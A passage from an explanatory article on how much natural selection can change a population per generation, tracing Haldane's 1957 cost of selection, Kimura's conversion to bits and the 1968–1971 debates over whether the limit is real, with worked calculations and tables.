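# How much natural selection can optimise per generation, and how that compares with engineering

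## Offspring, selection and bits: what is being counted

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because their carriers leave more or fewer surviving offspring than other individuals do. It requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some of those differences affect how many of an individual's offspring survive to breed).

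Organisms can leave only a limited number of offspring, which limits how much selection can change a population in one generation. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to work out that limit in 1957, and since 1961 biologists have also expressed it in bits, the unit of information theory. Published answers for a species like ours range from about one bit per generation to about ten thousand, so any comparison of evolution with deliberate design depends on which answer is used. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, made that comparison in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He started from a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that an hour of one graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not.

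### The genetic vocabulary

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a long string written in four chemical letters, called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. A locus is a place in the genome, which may be a single base or a whole gene, and the alternative versions that occur there are called alleles. Most animals carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but in many models in this literature each organism has only one. This simplifies the algebra and typically changes the answers by a factor of about two.

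New alleles arise by mutation, mostly through errors in copying DNA. In mammals, about one base in a hundred million changes per generation, and most of these changes have no effect or are harmful. An allele is fixed when every member of the population carries it. Its rise to fixation under selection is called a sweep.

The speed of a sweep depends on the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional difference the allele makes to expected surviving offspring. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) imagines a population that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed, in which the blue-eyed survive 20 per cent better, so s is 0.2. If eye colour passes intact from parent to child, the odds of blue against brown go from 1:1 to 1.2:1 after one generation and 1.44:1 after two. The blue-eyed share rises to 54.5 per cent after one generation and reaches 99 per cent after about 25. With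 an advantage of 1 per cent, reaching 99 per cent takes about 460 generations.

Allele frequencies also change by chance, which is called genetic drift. The parents of each generation are a finite sample of the previous one, so even an allele with no effect on survival becomes more common in some generations and rarer in others. In a population of N single-copy organisms, a new allele of this kind has one chance in N of drifting to fixation. Drift can also eliminate a useful allele while it is still rare. In *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, Motoo Kimura (1991) attributed the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes in molecules to drift.

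Whether selection or drift has more effect depends on the product of population size (N) and selective advantage (s). In the models in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), the influence of selection on which allele prevails rises most steeply where Ns is around 1. An advantage of 1 per cent in a population of 100 is therefore a borderline case.

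Recombination is the mixing of two parents' genomes in sexual reproduction. Yudkowsky's post shows why it matters with an example of two mutations, one that gives its carriers 50 per cent more offspring and another that gives its carriers 1 per cent more. An animal with only the first mutation will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the second can vanish even though it is useful. Geneticists call this interference. If the two kinds of animal mate, some of their descendants carry both mutations, and the survival of the 1 per cent mutation no longer depends entirely on the genome it arose in.

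### Why the number of offspring sets a ceiling

Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, regarded it as a fundamental property of natural selection that a better gene can replace worse ones while the population's size, limited by its environment, hardly changes. At constant size, each pair leaves two surviving offspring on average. If every pair produced exactly two, all of them would have to survive and breed to keep the population constant, so selection can act only when some pairs produce more than two.

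Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, call this surplus the reproductive excess. It is the number of offspring that a population could produce, if every member had the best genome present, beyond those needed to maintain its size. A pair with 16 offspring has an excess of 14. Selection uses this excess through selective deaths, which are the deaths that contribute to a change in allele frequency. If a fifth of a population of 1,000 carry a beneficial allele, and non-carriers are 10 per cent less likely to survive, the 800 non-carriers suffer 80 selective deaths that they would have avoided with the allele. Offspring never born also count, because bearing fewer young has the same effect on allele frequencies as losing the same number.

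One bit is a halving of the possibilities, so the ceiling in bits is the number of halvings it takes to get from offspring to survivors. If two of sixteen offspring survive, that is three halvings, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of offspring divided by survivors, here log₂(16/2) = 3. Yudkowsky used this example, and Worden's formula for a species with N offspring per pair, log₂(N/2), is the same calculation.

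High fecundity is less useful than it looks, because the ceiling is logarithmic and each further bit requires twice as many offspring. A pair with 4 offspring has a ceiling of 1 bit, a pair with 16 has a ceiling of 3, and a pair with 32 has a ceiling of 4. A fish that laid two million eggs would have 125,000 times as many offspring as the pair with 16, but its ceiling would be a little under 20 bits, less than seven times as high.

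Real selection falls short of the ceiling because many deaths are accidents. A flood, for example, drowns nestlings regardless of how well adapted they are. Matheson and colleagues treat such deaths, when they come before selection acts, as a cut in fecundity. If 8 of the 16 offspring die for reasons unconnected with their genes, selection can act only on the other 8, and the ceiling drops from 3 bits to 2. Even the remaining deaths are only partly selective, since a better genome improves an animal's odds but doesn't guarantee survival. For such reasons Yudkowsky put mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, the figure for four offspring per pair, although many mammals bear more than four.

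### Four quantities with one name

The three bits in the 16-to-2 example measure how severe the cull is, but not its genetic effect. If the 16 offspring were genetically identical, reducing them to two would still be three bits of culling, but no allele would change in frequency. Deriving a rate of adaptation from the severity of the cull therefore requires a further argument. Yudkowsky's version treats the figure as a budget for the entire gene pool, which all the alleles under selection must share. Later sections discuss the dispute over whether that is right.

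Kimura defined genetic information differently, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would occur by chance. His 1961 paper, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, brought bits into the subject. For a single allele that spreads to the whole population, the information gained is the negative logarithm of its starting frequency. If one individual in 1,024 carries the allele when selection begins, the gain is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. A starting frequency of one in 10,000 gives 13.3 bits.

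Haldane's cost of a sweep is nearly the same number in other units. In a single-copy population, as Matheson and colleagues set it out, the selective deaths needed for one sweep come to about −ln(p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the starting frequency. For one in ten thousand that is 9.2 population-sizes of deaths, and 9.2 is 13.3 bits in natural logarithms. The selection coefficient hardly matters unless it is large: a weakly favoured allele takes longer to spread, but the total is about the same. (Haldane's estimate of 300 generations per sweep rests on a total of this sort.)

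A third way is to count the correct sites in the genome. The physicist David MacKay did this in a 1999 model where every site is either good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. If the average individual has ten more good sites than its parents' generation did, the population has gained ten bits. This is easy to count in a simulation, but Worden objected that it needs "a privileged observer" who can tell the fit sites from the unfit, and that no such observer exists. Another difficulty is that a site with two possible states, filled at random, is already correct half the time, so correcting it means something different if it was random before than if it was reliably wrong.

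Relative information, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, deals with that difficulty by comparing probabilities. It is the quantity that Hledík and colleagues use:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

Here u runs over the possible outcomes, ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without. The mathematician John Baez has a plain reading of the formula. For Baez (2017), in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, it is how much you learn if you start with the hypothesis φ and then update to ψ. (Baez uses natural logarithms; dividing by ln 2 turns the result into bits.)

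If a fair coin is bent so that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the relative information is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), which is 0.44 − 0.25, or 0.19 bits. A coin that always lands heads gives 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time gives about 0.0003 bits, because for small shifts the measure grows as the square of the shift. This is why Baez jokes that "to first order, you're never learning anything", and it matters greatly when a population shifts many loci slightly instead of a few completely.

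If a population's evolution were rerun many times from the same start without selection, mutation and drift would scatter the outcomes. Selection would make them cluster, and D measures how far the clustered distribution departs from the scattered one. If selection reliably fixes n particular bases that would otherwise have been equally likely to be any of the four letters, D is 2n bits.

The formula may give different answers for whole genomes, phenotypes (the visible traits) and the state of the entire population. Hledík and colleagues prove that the phenotype never contains more information than the genome, which never contains more than the population's state. Comparing the parents that selection picks with parents picked at random gives the selection cost per parent, C, which is used in a later and more general bound.

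The four quantities agree in extreme cases. Suppose an allele starts at a frequency of 50 per cent, and a cull removes exactly half the young, including every individual without the allele. The strength of selection, the improbability of the starting frequency and the relative information are then each 1 bit. The count of sites is also 1, if a site that goes from 50 per cent to certainty is counted as one. The quantities differ when selection is weak and acts on many loci.

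### One generation, counted four ways

Suppose a large population has genomes of 1,000 sites, each equally likely to be good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. Each pair has four offspring, the fitter half of all the offspring breed, and mating shuffles the sites freely. The offspring average 500 good sites, with a standard deviation of about 16. The fitter half average about 512.6, and so do their own offspring, because shuffling moves alleles between individuals without changing how common they are. Each good allele has gone from 50 per cent of the population to 51.26 per cent. How many bits did selection contribute?

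| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of selection | log₂ of four young over two survivors | 1 |
| Improbability | rise in log₂ of the chance that a random genome has all 1,000 good alleles | 36 |
| Sites put right | 512.6 minus 500 | 12.6 |
| Relative information | 1,000 independent sites, each moved from 50 to 51.26 per cent | 0.46 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the largest answer is nearly eighty times the smallest because the rows measure different quantities. A ceiling proved for one quantity does not necessarily apply to the others, and finding that another quantity grows by dozens of bits per generation does not refute it.

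Much of the later disagreement comes from moving between different senses of information. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the post had defined a bit as the ability to eliminate half the possibilities, then drawn a conclusion about how much of the human genome is meaningful, which is information in another sense. Worden made a similar objection to MacKay. He argued that MacKay had no useful measure of genetic information, so MacKay's thousands of bits could not contradict a limit on information expressed in the phenotype.

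## 1957 to 1961: Haldane's cost of selection and Kimura's first figure in bits

Haldane opened his 1957 paper, *The Cost of Natural Selection* (reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990), with a problem familiar to cattle breeders. A breeder wants several qualities in a herd, and perhaps one cow in a hundred has them all. But cows have few calves, so the breeder cannot cull even half of the females, let alone ninety-nine in a hundred.

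Wild animals are in a similar position, and Haldane's example was the peppered moth. Until about 1800 most of these moths were pale, which hid them on lichen-covered trees. Then factory smoke killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, birds ate the pale moths, and a gene for dark colour spread. The naturalist H. B. D. Kettlewell had shown that the frequency of the more conspicuous form could halve in a single day. Haldane wrote that if ten other independently inherited characters had come under equally intense selection at the same time, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the original type, or one in 1,024, would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. The species could have survived the same ten episodes if they had been spread over different centuries.

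Haldane thought it fairly obvious that selection cannot act intensely on many traits at once. He added an estimate of how many deaths each change requires.

### The deaths in one sweep

Haldane imagined a slightly harmful allele that selection keeps rare but new mutations keep from disappearing. Then the environment changes and the allele becomes useful. He assumed that about one individual in 10,000 shows the allele's trait at that moment, which he considered typical of human traits that are disadvantageous but not lethal.

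The simplest case is a population of N single-copy organisms, in which a fraction p carry the allele. The other (1−p)N do not, and their chance of survival is lower by a proportion s. In the notation of Matheson and colleagues, the selective deaths in one generation are therefore

s(1−p)N.

The frequency of the allele meanwhile rises by about s·p(1−p). Dividing the deaths by the rise gives N/p, the number of deaths per unit of frequency gained, and s has cancelled out. Adding up the deaths from the starting frequency p₀ to fixation gives

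N ∫ dp/p = −ln(p₀) × N.

Every doubling of the allele's frequency therefore takes the same number of deaths, N × ln 2, or about 0.69 N. In a population of 10,000, going from one carrier to two takes about 6,900 selective deaths, and so does going from 5,000 carriers to 10,000. The whole sweep is 13.3 doublings and takes about 92,000 deaths. Half of them occur before the allele reaches 1 per cent, because at that stage nearly everybody lacks the allele and suffers the extra mortality.

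Weak selection kills fewer individuals per generation, but for proportionally more generations. The cancellation is only approximate, however. Summing the deaths generation by generation, for an allele that starts at one in 10,000, gives these totals:

| Selection coefficient (s) | Generations to reach 99 per cent | Selective deaths, in population-sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13,800 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,370 | 9.2 |
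| 0.1 | 131 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The cost of selection falls noticeably only when selection is very intense. If every non-carrier dies in the first generation, the deaths end there. Under weak selection, most non-carriers survive and produce more non-carriers, so the deaths continue for many generations. Most species cannot reproduce fast enough to recover immediately from such intense selection, however. If one individual in 10,000 survived, each survivor would need 10,000 surviving offspring to restore the population in one generation.

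The cost depends more on the allele's starting frequency than on the selection coefficient s, but not strongly. Haldane calculated a cost of 4.6 times the population size for an allele that starts at 1 per cent and 13.8 times for one that starts at one in a million. He also pointed out that an allele with a barely visible effect takes as many deaths to establish as one with a large effect.

### Two copies of each gene

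In animals with two copies of the genome, the cost also depends on dominance, or how much of the allele's effect a single copy produces. Suppose one copy gives half the benefit of two, so that the relative fitnesses for two copies, one copy and none are 1, 1−s and 1−2s. There are then 2s(1−p)N selective deaths per generation, twice the number for a single-copy genome, while the frequency still rises by about s·p(1−p). Total selective deaths therefore double to −2 ln(p₀) × N. For a starting frequency p₀ of one in 10,000, this is 18.4 times the population size, which Matheson and colleagues give as the representative figure.

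Haldane's own figure for this case was slightly higher, at 19.8, because he assumed that one *individual* in 10,000 showed the trait. Nearly all of those individuals have one copy of the allele out of a possible two, so its frequency is only one in 20,000.

Other degrees of dominance give very different costs. The cost is 9.9 for a fully dominant allele, where one copy is as good as two, and about 79 if a single copy gives only a tenth of the benefit of two. For a fully recessive allele, which has no effect unless an individual has two copies, it is about 105, even though Haldane started the allele at a frequency of 1 per cent. The cost is high for rare recessive alleles because nearly all their carriers have just one copy and die at the same rate as non-carriers, so most of the deaths don't change the allele's frequency.

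Haldane expected most costs to lie between 10 and 100, and took 30 as his working value to allow for occasional high ones. The choice of 30 was a judgement about which kinds of allele matter in evolution. A reader who thought recessive alleles were unimportant could reasonably have chosen 20.

### From 30 population-sizes to 300 generations

If each sweep requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size, and a new sweep is completed every n generations, then selective deaths must average 30/n of the population per generation. How large can that fraction be?

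Haldane measured it by what he called the intensity of selection, I, the natural logarithm of the best type's survival divided by the average survival. He illustrated it with data on babies born in one London district. About 95.5 per cent of all babies survived birth and the first month, against 98.5 per cent of those who weighed between 7.5 and 8.5 pounds. The intensity was therefore ln(0.985/0.955), or 0.03. For a steady succession of sweeps, the formula is

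I = 30/n.

A species whose reproductive capacity is half of what it would be after adapting has a selection intensity of ln 2, or 0.69, which allows one substitution every 43 generations. Haldane regarded this as fairly intense selection, comparable to that on the peppered moth, and doubted that it had been common. At one substitution every 7.5 generations, fitness would fall to 2 per cent of the optimum, which he thought hardly compatible with survival. He preferred an intensity of 0.1, or roughly 10 per cent selection, which gives his well-known figure of one substitution every 300 generations.

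The 10 per cent was Haldane's informed guess, not a figure derived from the fecundity of any species, and he knew that the tolerable amount would vary. Where disease or competition for food limits a species' numbers as it becomes crowded, he expected a moderate fall in reproductive capacity to have little effect. At the edges of its range, where cold or salinity kills regardless of crowding, the species may need all the offspring it can produce. Haldane also thought that in exceptional cases, such as the first land vertebrates or the first colonists of an island, animals might have had so few competitors and predators that they could survive with a tenth of their descendants' reproductive capacity. By his formula, that would permit a sweep every 13 generations.

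In his summary, Haldane gave 300 generations as the *mean* time per substitution when evolution goes at its ordinary pace. Later readers generally took one substitution per 300 generations as the maximum rate. Kimura later wrote in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* that Haldane had shown that in mammals the rate "cannot greatly exceed one per 300 generations". The neutral theory grew out of the conflict between this supposed maximum and the much faster rate of change that biologists later found in proteins.

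Haldane compared his estimate of one substitution per 300 generations with the fossil record. At that rate, two related species that differ at 1,000 loci would have taken at least 300,000 generations to diverge. The palaeontologist F. E. Zeuner had concluded that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve, and Haldane called the agreement satisfactory. The test was weak because nobody knew how many loci separated two species. Haldane thought that the visible differences might depend mainly on as few as twenty substitutions, and that the total might be several thousand. Those numbers give divergence times from 6,000 to about a million generations. He ended the paper by warning that his conclusions "will probably need drastic revision".

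### Why simultaneous sweeps save nothing

Haldane doubted that selecting several alleles together would get round the limit, and he used an example about bacteria to explain why. Suppose that three useful alleles each occur in one bacterium in 10,000. In a population of a trillion (10¹²), about one bacterium will have all three by chance. Its descendants could take over in a single sweep, which might well be quicker than three sweeps one after another. But the combination starts at a frequency of one in a trillion, so its cost of selection is −ln(10⁻¹²), or 27.6, exactly three times the 9.2 for a single allele.

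The selective deaths are the same either way, because the probabilities of the three alleles multiply and the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. Haldane used the same reasoning against theories in which many minor genes evolve to adjust the effect of a major one. Ten such adjustments would take as many deaths as there are individuals in 300 generations, and he thought even geological time was too short for this to happen at thousands of loci.

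### Kimura's conversion to bits

In 1961 Kimura turned Haldane's cost into a rate of information gain. His measure of the information in a sweep, −log₂(p₀), differs from the single-copy cost, −ln(p₀), only by a factor of ln 2. So if H is the information gained per generation and Lₑ is the *substitutional load*, Kimura's name for the fitness lost per generation through substitutions,

H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ.

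Each doubling of an allele's frequency is one bit and takes 0.69 N selective deaths, so a population that averages 0.69 N selective deaths per generation gains one bit per generation. The formula also works for organisms with two copies of each gene if a single copy gives half the benefit. The chance that both of an individual's copies are the favoured allele is p₀², so the number of bits doubles, as does the number of deaths.

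Kimura put the load at 0.199 per generation. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation, or one bit every three and a half generations or so. With Haldane's intensity of 0.1 as the load, the result would have been 0.14 bits.

Kimura used this rate to estimate that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ (100 million) bits since the beginning of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago. This is consistent with a generation of about one year, which gives 0.29 × 500 million, or 145 million bits. A generation of 20 years throughout would give only about 7 million.

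Kimura interpreted the 100 million bits as the improvement in organisation between those early ancestors and today's higher animals. He had already published the calculation in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), where he compared the total with the physicist Walter Elsasser's estimate that a human organism contains between 10⁷ and 10⁹ bits. Kimura's figure is in the middle of that range, but a rate ten times higher or lower would also have roughly fitted. The human genome's three billion bases could hold 6 billion bits at two bits each, so Kimura's total would fill less than 2 per cent of it.

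### Where 0.199 came from

Kimura calculated the load of 0.199 from a hypothesis rather than measuring it. His "principle of minimum genetic load" holds that evolution adjusts a species' mutation rate, and the dominance of its mutations, to minimise the total loss of fitness. A high mutation rate reduces fitness because more individuals suffer from harmful mutations. A low rate also reduces it, because useful alleles are then rarer when the environment changes, and spreading them takes more selective deaths. The total loss is smallest at an intermediate rate.

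To find the minimum, Kimura used Haldane's substitution rate of one per 300 generations and a measure of the total damage done by harmful mutations, which he took from a 1956 paper by Newton Morton, James Crow and Hermann Muller. The calculation gave a mutation rate of 0.0585 per egg or sperm and implied that a single copy of a harmful mutation has about 2 per cent of the effect of two copies. Both results agreed fairly well with observations of fruit flies. The calculated load was 0.098 from harmful mutations and 0.199 from substitutions.

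The 0.29 bits cannot independently support Haldane's guess of one substitution per 300 generations, because that guess went into the calculation. A load of 0.199 per generation over 300 generations also implies selective deaths of about 60 times the population size per substitution, against Haldane's 30. The difference probably comes from Kimura's assumption that useful alleles start out as recessive as seriously harmful ones. Nearly recessive alleles take more selective deaths to establish.

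In *On the evolutionary adjustment of spontaneous mutation rates* (1967), he conceded that this assumption might be implausible, and he cited evidence that mildly harmful mutations are less recessive than lethal ones. He then tried a version of the theory in which only the mutation rate adjusts. In that version, the optimum mutation rate equals the rate of substitution, one in 300 per egg or sperm. This is less than a tenth of the observed rate in higher organisms, which is at least a few per cent.

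Kimura tried to rescue the principle by supposing that environments change slowly, so that a useful allele goes through a neutral period in which mutation alone makes it more common. (He credited the idea to Haldane, who in 1957 had written that slow change would not affect his general conclusions.) This could cut the cost of a substitution by about a third. If the species also tolerated a load of about 0.25, it could complete a substitution every 100 generations, but the predicted mutation rate was still too low. Kimura noted that the total load changed very little near its minimum. Raising the mutation rate fourfold, to about the fruit fly's actual rate, increased the load by only about 10 per cent. The fly's mutation rate is therefore compatible with the principle, but a wide range of other rates would have been too, and selection for the exact optimum would be weak.

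The loads in these revised versions range from about 0.115 to 0.25, or 0.17 to 0.36 bits per generation by the formula. So the failure of the original argument does not by itself change the answer much.

Recessiveness causes a more serious problem in the conversion to bits. At 0.29 bits per generation, a substitution that takes 300 generations gains about 86 bits. But under Kimura's definition of information, an allele that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 gains 13.3 bits, or 26.6 if both copies count. A recessive allele requires more deaths to spread, but its starting frequency is no more improbable, so a formula that converts all deaths into bits overstates the gain. At 26.6 bits per substitution and one substitution every 300 generations, the gain is about 0.09 bits per generation. Kimura's 0.29 is best read as a rough estimate that selection gains some fraction of a bit per generation,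 if Haldane's pace is right.

### The assumptions behind both figures

Haldane and Kimura both treated the loci as independent. In Haldane's calculation, if selection at one locus lowers the population's fitness by a small fraction d₁ and selection at another lowers it by d₂, the combined fitness is (1−d₁)(1−d₂), with a further factor for each additional locus under selection. When the fractions are small, the product is close to e raised to the power −(d₁ + d₂ + …), so the intensities of selection add. Each sweep therefore adds its full number of selective deaths to the total, whether the sweeps overlap or follow one another. The calculation leaves out epistasis, in which an individual with several unfavourable alleles might fare much worse than their separate effects would suggest. A single death might then advance many sweeps at once.

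The optimum in the formula is also a hypothetical individual that has the favoured allele at every locus under selection. If twenty sweeps are in progress and each allele has reached 10 per cent, such an individual occurs once in 10²⁰ births. One of the main objections to Haldane's estimate of 300 generations became that it compares a population's fitness with that of an animal that has probably never existed.

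Both men also assumed a population so large that there is no drift and an advantageous allele always spreads. Hledík and colleagues trace the strictness of Kimura's limit to this deterministic assumption, because in a finite population weak selection can shift the odds of an outcome, and so gain information, at a far lower cost of selection than it takes to make the outcome certain.

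## 1968 to 1971: is the cost a real limit?

Haldane's figure of one substitution every 300 generations became controversial once biologists could compare the proteins of different species. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its gene specifies each amino acid with three bases. The differences between two mammals' haemoglobins therefore indicate how many substitutions have occurred since their common ancestor.

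Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, averaged such comparisons and found about one substitution every 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. Such a chain is encoded by 300 bases, and Kimura took a mammal's genome to have 4 billion, enough for 13 million chains. If they all changed at the same rate, mammals would have substituted about one base every two years across the whole genome.

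For a mammal with a four-year generation, that is two substitutions per generation, or 600 times Haldane's pace. Matheson and colleagues recount that Kimura and his colleague Tomoko Ohta later put rates like this into Haldane's formula. If each substitution requires deaths totalling 30 times the population size, two substitutions per generation require a selection intensity of 60. The ideal animal would have to leave e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as many surviving offspring as the average one.

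Kimura concluded that most of these substitutions came from drift, which requires no selective deaths. *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution* calls this neutral theory a "daring challenge to evolutionary orthodoxy". If each of N single-copy organisms has a chance u of a new neutral mutation, the population acquires Nu of them per generation. Each mutation has a 1 in N chance of fixation, so the population fixes u neutral mutations per generation, whatever its size.

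The weak step is extrapolating from a few proteins to the entire genome, because only about 1 per cent of a mammal's DNA codes for proteins. For that part alone, Kimura's rate is about one amino-acid substitution every 200 years, or every 50 generations for the same mammal. This is still six times Haldane's rate, so the conflict is much smaller but remains. Meanwhile, several biologists argued that Haldane's limit was mistaken.

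### Can one death count towards many sweeps?

The British biologist John Maynard Smith, a former student of Haldane's, replied to Kimura within months in *"Haldane's Dilemma" and the Rate of Evolution* (1968). Haldane had added up the deaths locus by locus, as though each death could advance only one sweep. Maynard Smith instead assumed truncation selection, with the least fit half of the population dying each generation. An animal in the bottom half usually lacks the favoured allele at many loci, so its death advances the sweeps at all of them.

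Suppose the population with 1,000 sites, each with a good allele at 50 per cent, produces 10,000 offspring and the fitter half survive. At any one site, 5,000 of the offspring carry the good allele. About 2,437 carriers and 2,563 non-carriers die, so the non-carriers suffer 126 more deaths than they would have at the carriers' death rate. Haldane's method adds up these excess deaths over the 1,000 sites, for a total of 126,000. Only 5,000 animals died, so the method counts each death about 25 times.

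Maynard Smith's model assumes that the surviving half can always restore the population. In every generation, each pair must therefore have at least four young left after accidental deaths. Matheson and colleagues find it unclear how much of the faster adaptation in the model comes from deaths that count many times, and how much from this guaranteed supply of offspring. The model also requires deaths to depend on an individual's rank. That is reasonable for birds competing for a fixed number of territories, but not for a frost that kills every plant without a certain allele, however many plants that is.

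Truncation selection is an extreme form of epistasis, because the value of an allele depends on whether the rest of the genome puts its carrier near the threshold. Kimura and Crow found that epistasis could make sweeps much more expensive. They considered two favoured alleles, each starting at a frequency of one in a thousand, and varied the benefit of having both:

| Benefit of having both alleles | Cost of both sweeps, in population-sizes |
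|---|---|
| The same as having one | 6.9 |
| Twice as much as having one | 13.8 |
| Three times as much | 19.3 |
| Neither allele helps without the other | 1,006 |

The last cost is enormous because only one individual in a million has both alleles at the start. While the combination is so rare, selection barely changes the frequency of either allele, but this method counts almost the whole population as selective deaths.

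Both results can be right, since they concern different kinds of epistasis. Kimura and Crow fixed the fitness of each combination of alleles in advance. Under truncation selection, the threshold moves with the population, so an individual with one more good allele than its competitors benefits at once, even if no individual has all of them. Kimura and Crow also measured each individual's disadvantage against an individual with both alleles, and a population of 100,000 would probably not contain such an individual at the start.

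Grant and Flake (1974), in *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, argued that there were several realistic ways round the limit. These depended on gene interactions, linkage between genes, or the size and structure of the population, and all required special conditions.

### The best animal alive

The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens criticised the use of the ideal animal in *Remarks on the Substitutional Load* (1970). With dozens of sweeps in progress, no such animal exists, so no animal has to produce the huge number of offspring that Haldane's formula requires of it. Ewens instead asked how much fitter than average the best living individual would be.

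Whether the cost is a real limit depends on how much fitness varies. In a population with one copy of each gene per individual, an allele with advantage s and frequency p adds s²p(1−p) to the variance in fitness, and its frequency rises by about s·p(1−p) per generation. Each generation's contribution to the variance is therefore about s times the rise in frequency. Over a whole sweep the frequency rises from near 0 to 1, so the contributions add up to about s. If a new sweep begins every n generations, the variance at any one time averages about s/n.

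The best of a million individuals is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If Haldane's 10 per cent is the most by which its fitness can exceed the average, then

4.9 √(s/n) = 0.1, so n ≈ 2,400 s.

For an advantage of 1 per cent, n is 24, which Matheson and colleagues round to 20 generations per sweep. Nearly 60 sweeps would then be in progress at once. An animal with all the favoured alleles would be about 47 per cent fitter than average, but the best living animal would be only 10 per cent fitter.

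Weaker selection widens the gap between the ideal animal and the best living one. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent per allele, Ewens's formula allows a sweep every 2.4 generations, with thousands in progress at once. The ideal animal would be 46 times as fit as the average, while the best living animal would still be only 10 per cent fitter than average. Population size makes little difference, because even the best of a billion animals is only about 6 standard deviations above the mean. The assumed 10 per cent matters much more. If the best animal could be 20 per cent fitter than average, a sweep with a 1 per cent advantage could occur every 6 generations.

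Ewens's argument refutes the figure of 10²⁶ offspring, because the animal that would have to produce that many never exists. But Matheson and colleagues point out that it does not address the other half of Haldane's argument, that each sweep requires a certain number of selective deaths.

### Sweeps on a budget of offspring

In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently derived a limit from those deaths. Nei's paper was *Fertility Excess Necessary for Gene Substitution in Regulated Populations*, and Felsenstein's was *On the Biological Significance of the Cost of Gene Substitution*. Both considered a population whose members carry one copy of each gene and in which each adult has k offspring, not counting any lost to accidents before selection acts.

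As in Haldane's calculation, each sweep lowers average survival by a factor of 1−s(1−p), and for independent loci the factors multiply to roughly e raised to the power −Σs(1−p), where Σ means the sum over all sweeps in progress. To maintain the population, k times the average survival must be at least 1, and so

Σ s(1−p) ≤ ln(k).

Haldane had already shown that each sweep contributes −ln(p₀) to this sum over its lifetime. With a new sweep every n generations, the sum averages −ln(p₀)/n. The shortest possible interval between sweeps is therefore

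n = −ln(p₀) / ln(k).

This is a budget in bits. Dividing the top and bottom by ln 2 turns the formula into

n = log₂(1/p₀) / log₂(k).

The numerator is Kimura's measure of the information in a sweep, and the denominator is the most bits selection can add per generation, given the number of offspring. With k = 1.1, that maximum is 0.1375 bits. Fixing an allele that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so the population needs at least 97 generations.

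| Offspring per adult (k) | Budget, in bits per generation | Generations per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 97 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 |

The last row corresponds to 20 children per couple if no child dies by accident. Matheson and colleagues give 20 as about the most that women can easily bear.

The figure of 97 generations is about a third of Haldane's 300 almost entirely because Nei and Felsenstein's calculation assumes fewer deaths per sweep. It uses 9.2 times the population size, the value for a single-copy population, where Haldane used 30 times. With Haldane's value, k = 1.1 would give 315 generations.

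Ewens's 24 generations and the 97 from Nei and Felsenstein's formula both rest on the same 10 per cent, but they differ because of how the formula is derived. The derivation gives full survival only to an offspring with every favoured allele, so if none has them all, even the best offspring in the population die at a high rate. This counts against Matheson and colleagues' argument that the later limit escapes Ewens's objection because it compares the offspring available with the offspring needed, and no ideal individual has to exist. The derivation also adds up the deaths at different loci, a step Maynard Smith had disputed.

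Whether this is realistic depends on what kills the offspring. If a lake becomes saltier, fish that lack the alleles for salt tolerance die, even if all the other fish lack them too. Geneticists call this hard selection. If seedlings compete for a fixed number of gaps in a forest, the best seedlings fill them, however far they are from perfection. This is soft selection. Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, accepts that soft selection reduces or eliminates the cost, but expects hard selection to dominate when the environment keeps changing in one direction. Nei and Felsenstein's limit therefore applies best to hard selection, and Ewens's to soft selection.

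### Slower evolution or extinction?

Nei and Felsenstein obtained the same formula but drew different conclusions from it. Nei considered a crowded population of constant size. If such a population produces too few offspring to sustain a given rate of sweeps, the sweeps take longer. Kimura and Crow had made a similar point in 1969, adding that such a species might eventually lose out to a faster-evolving competitor.

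Felsenstein considered a population whose environment keeps getting worse. The population dies out if it cannot adapt quickly enough even when its numbers are low and food is plentiful. Williams (1997), in *Haldane's "The Cost of Natural Selection"*, asked an online newsgroup why Haldane had considered only deteriorating environments. Felsenstein replied that the change in the environment imposes the cost, not the selection that responds to it. He wrote that a favourable mutation arising in a stable environment carries no cost and makes the population better able to bear such costs in future.

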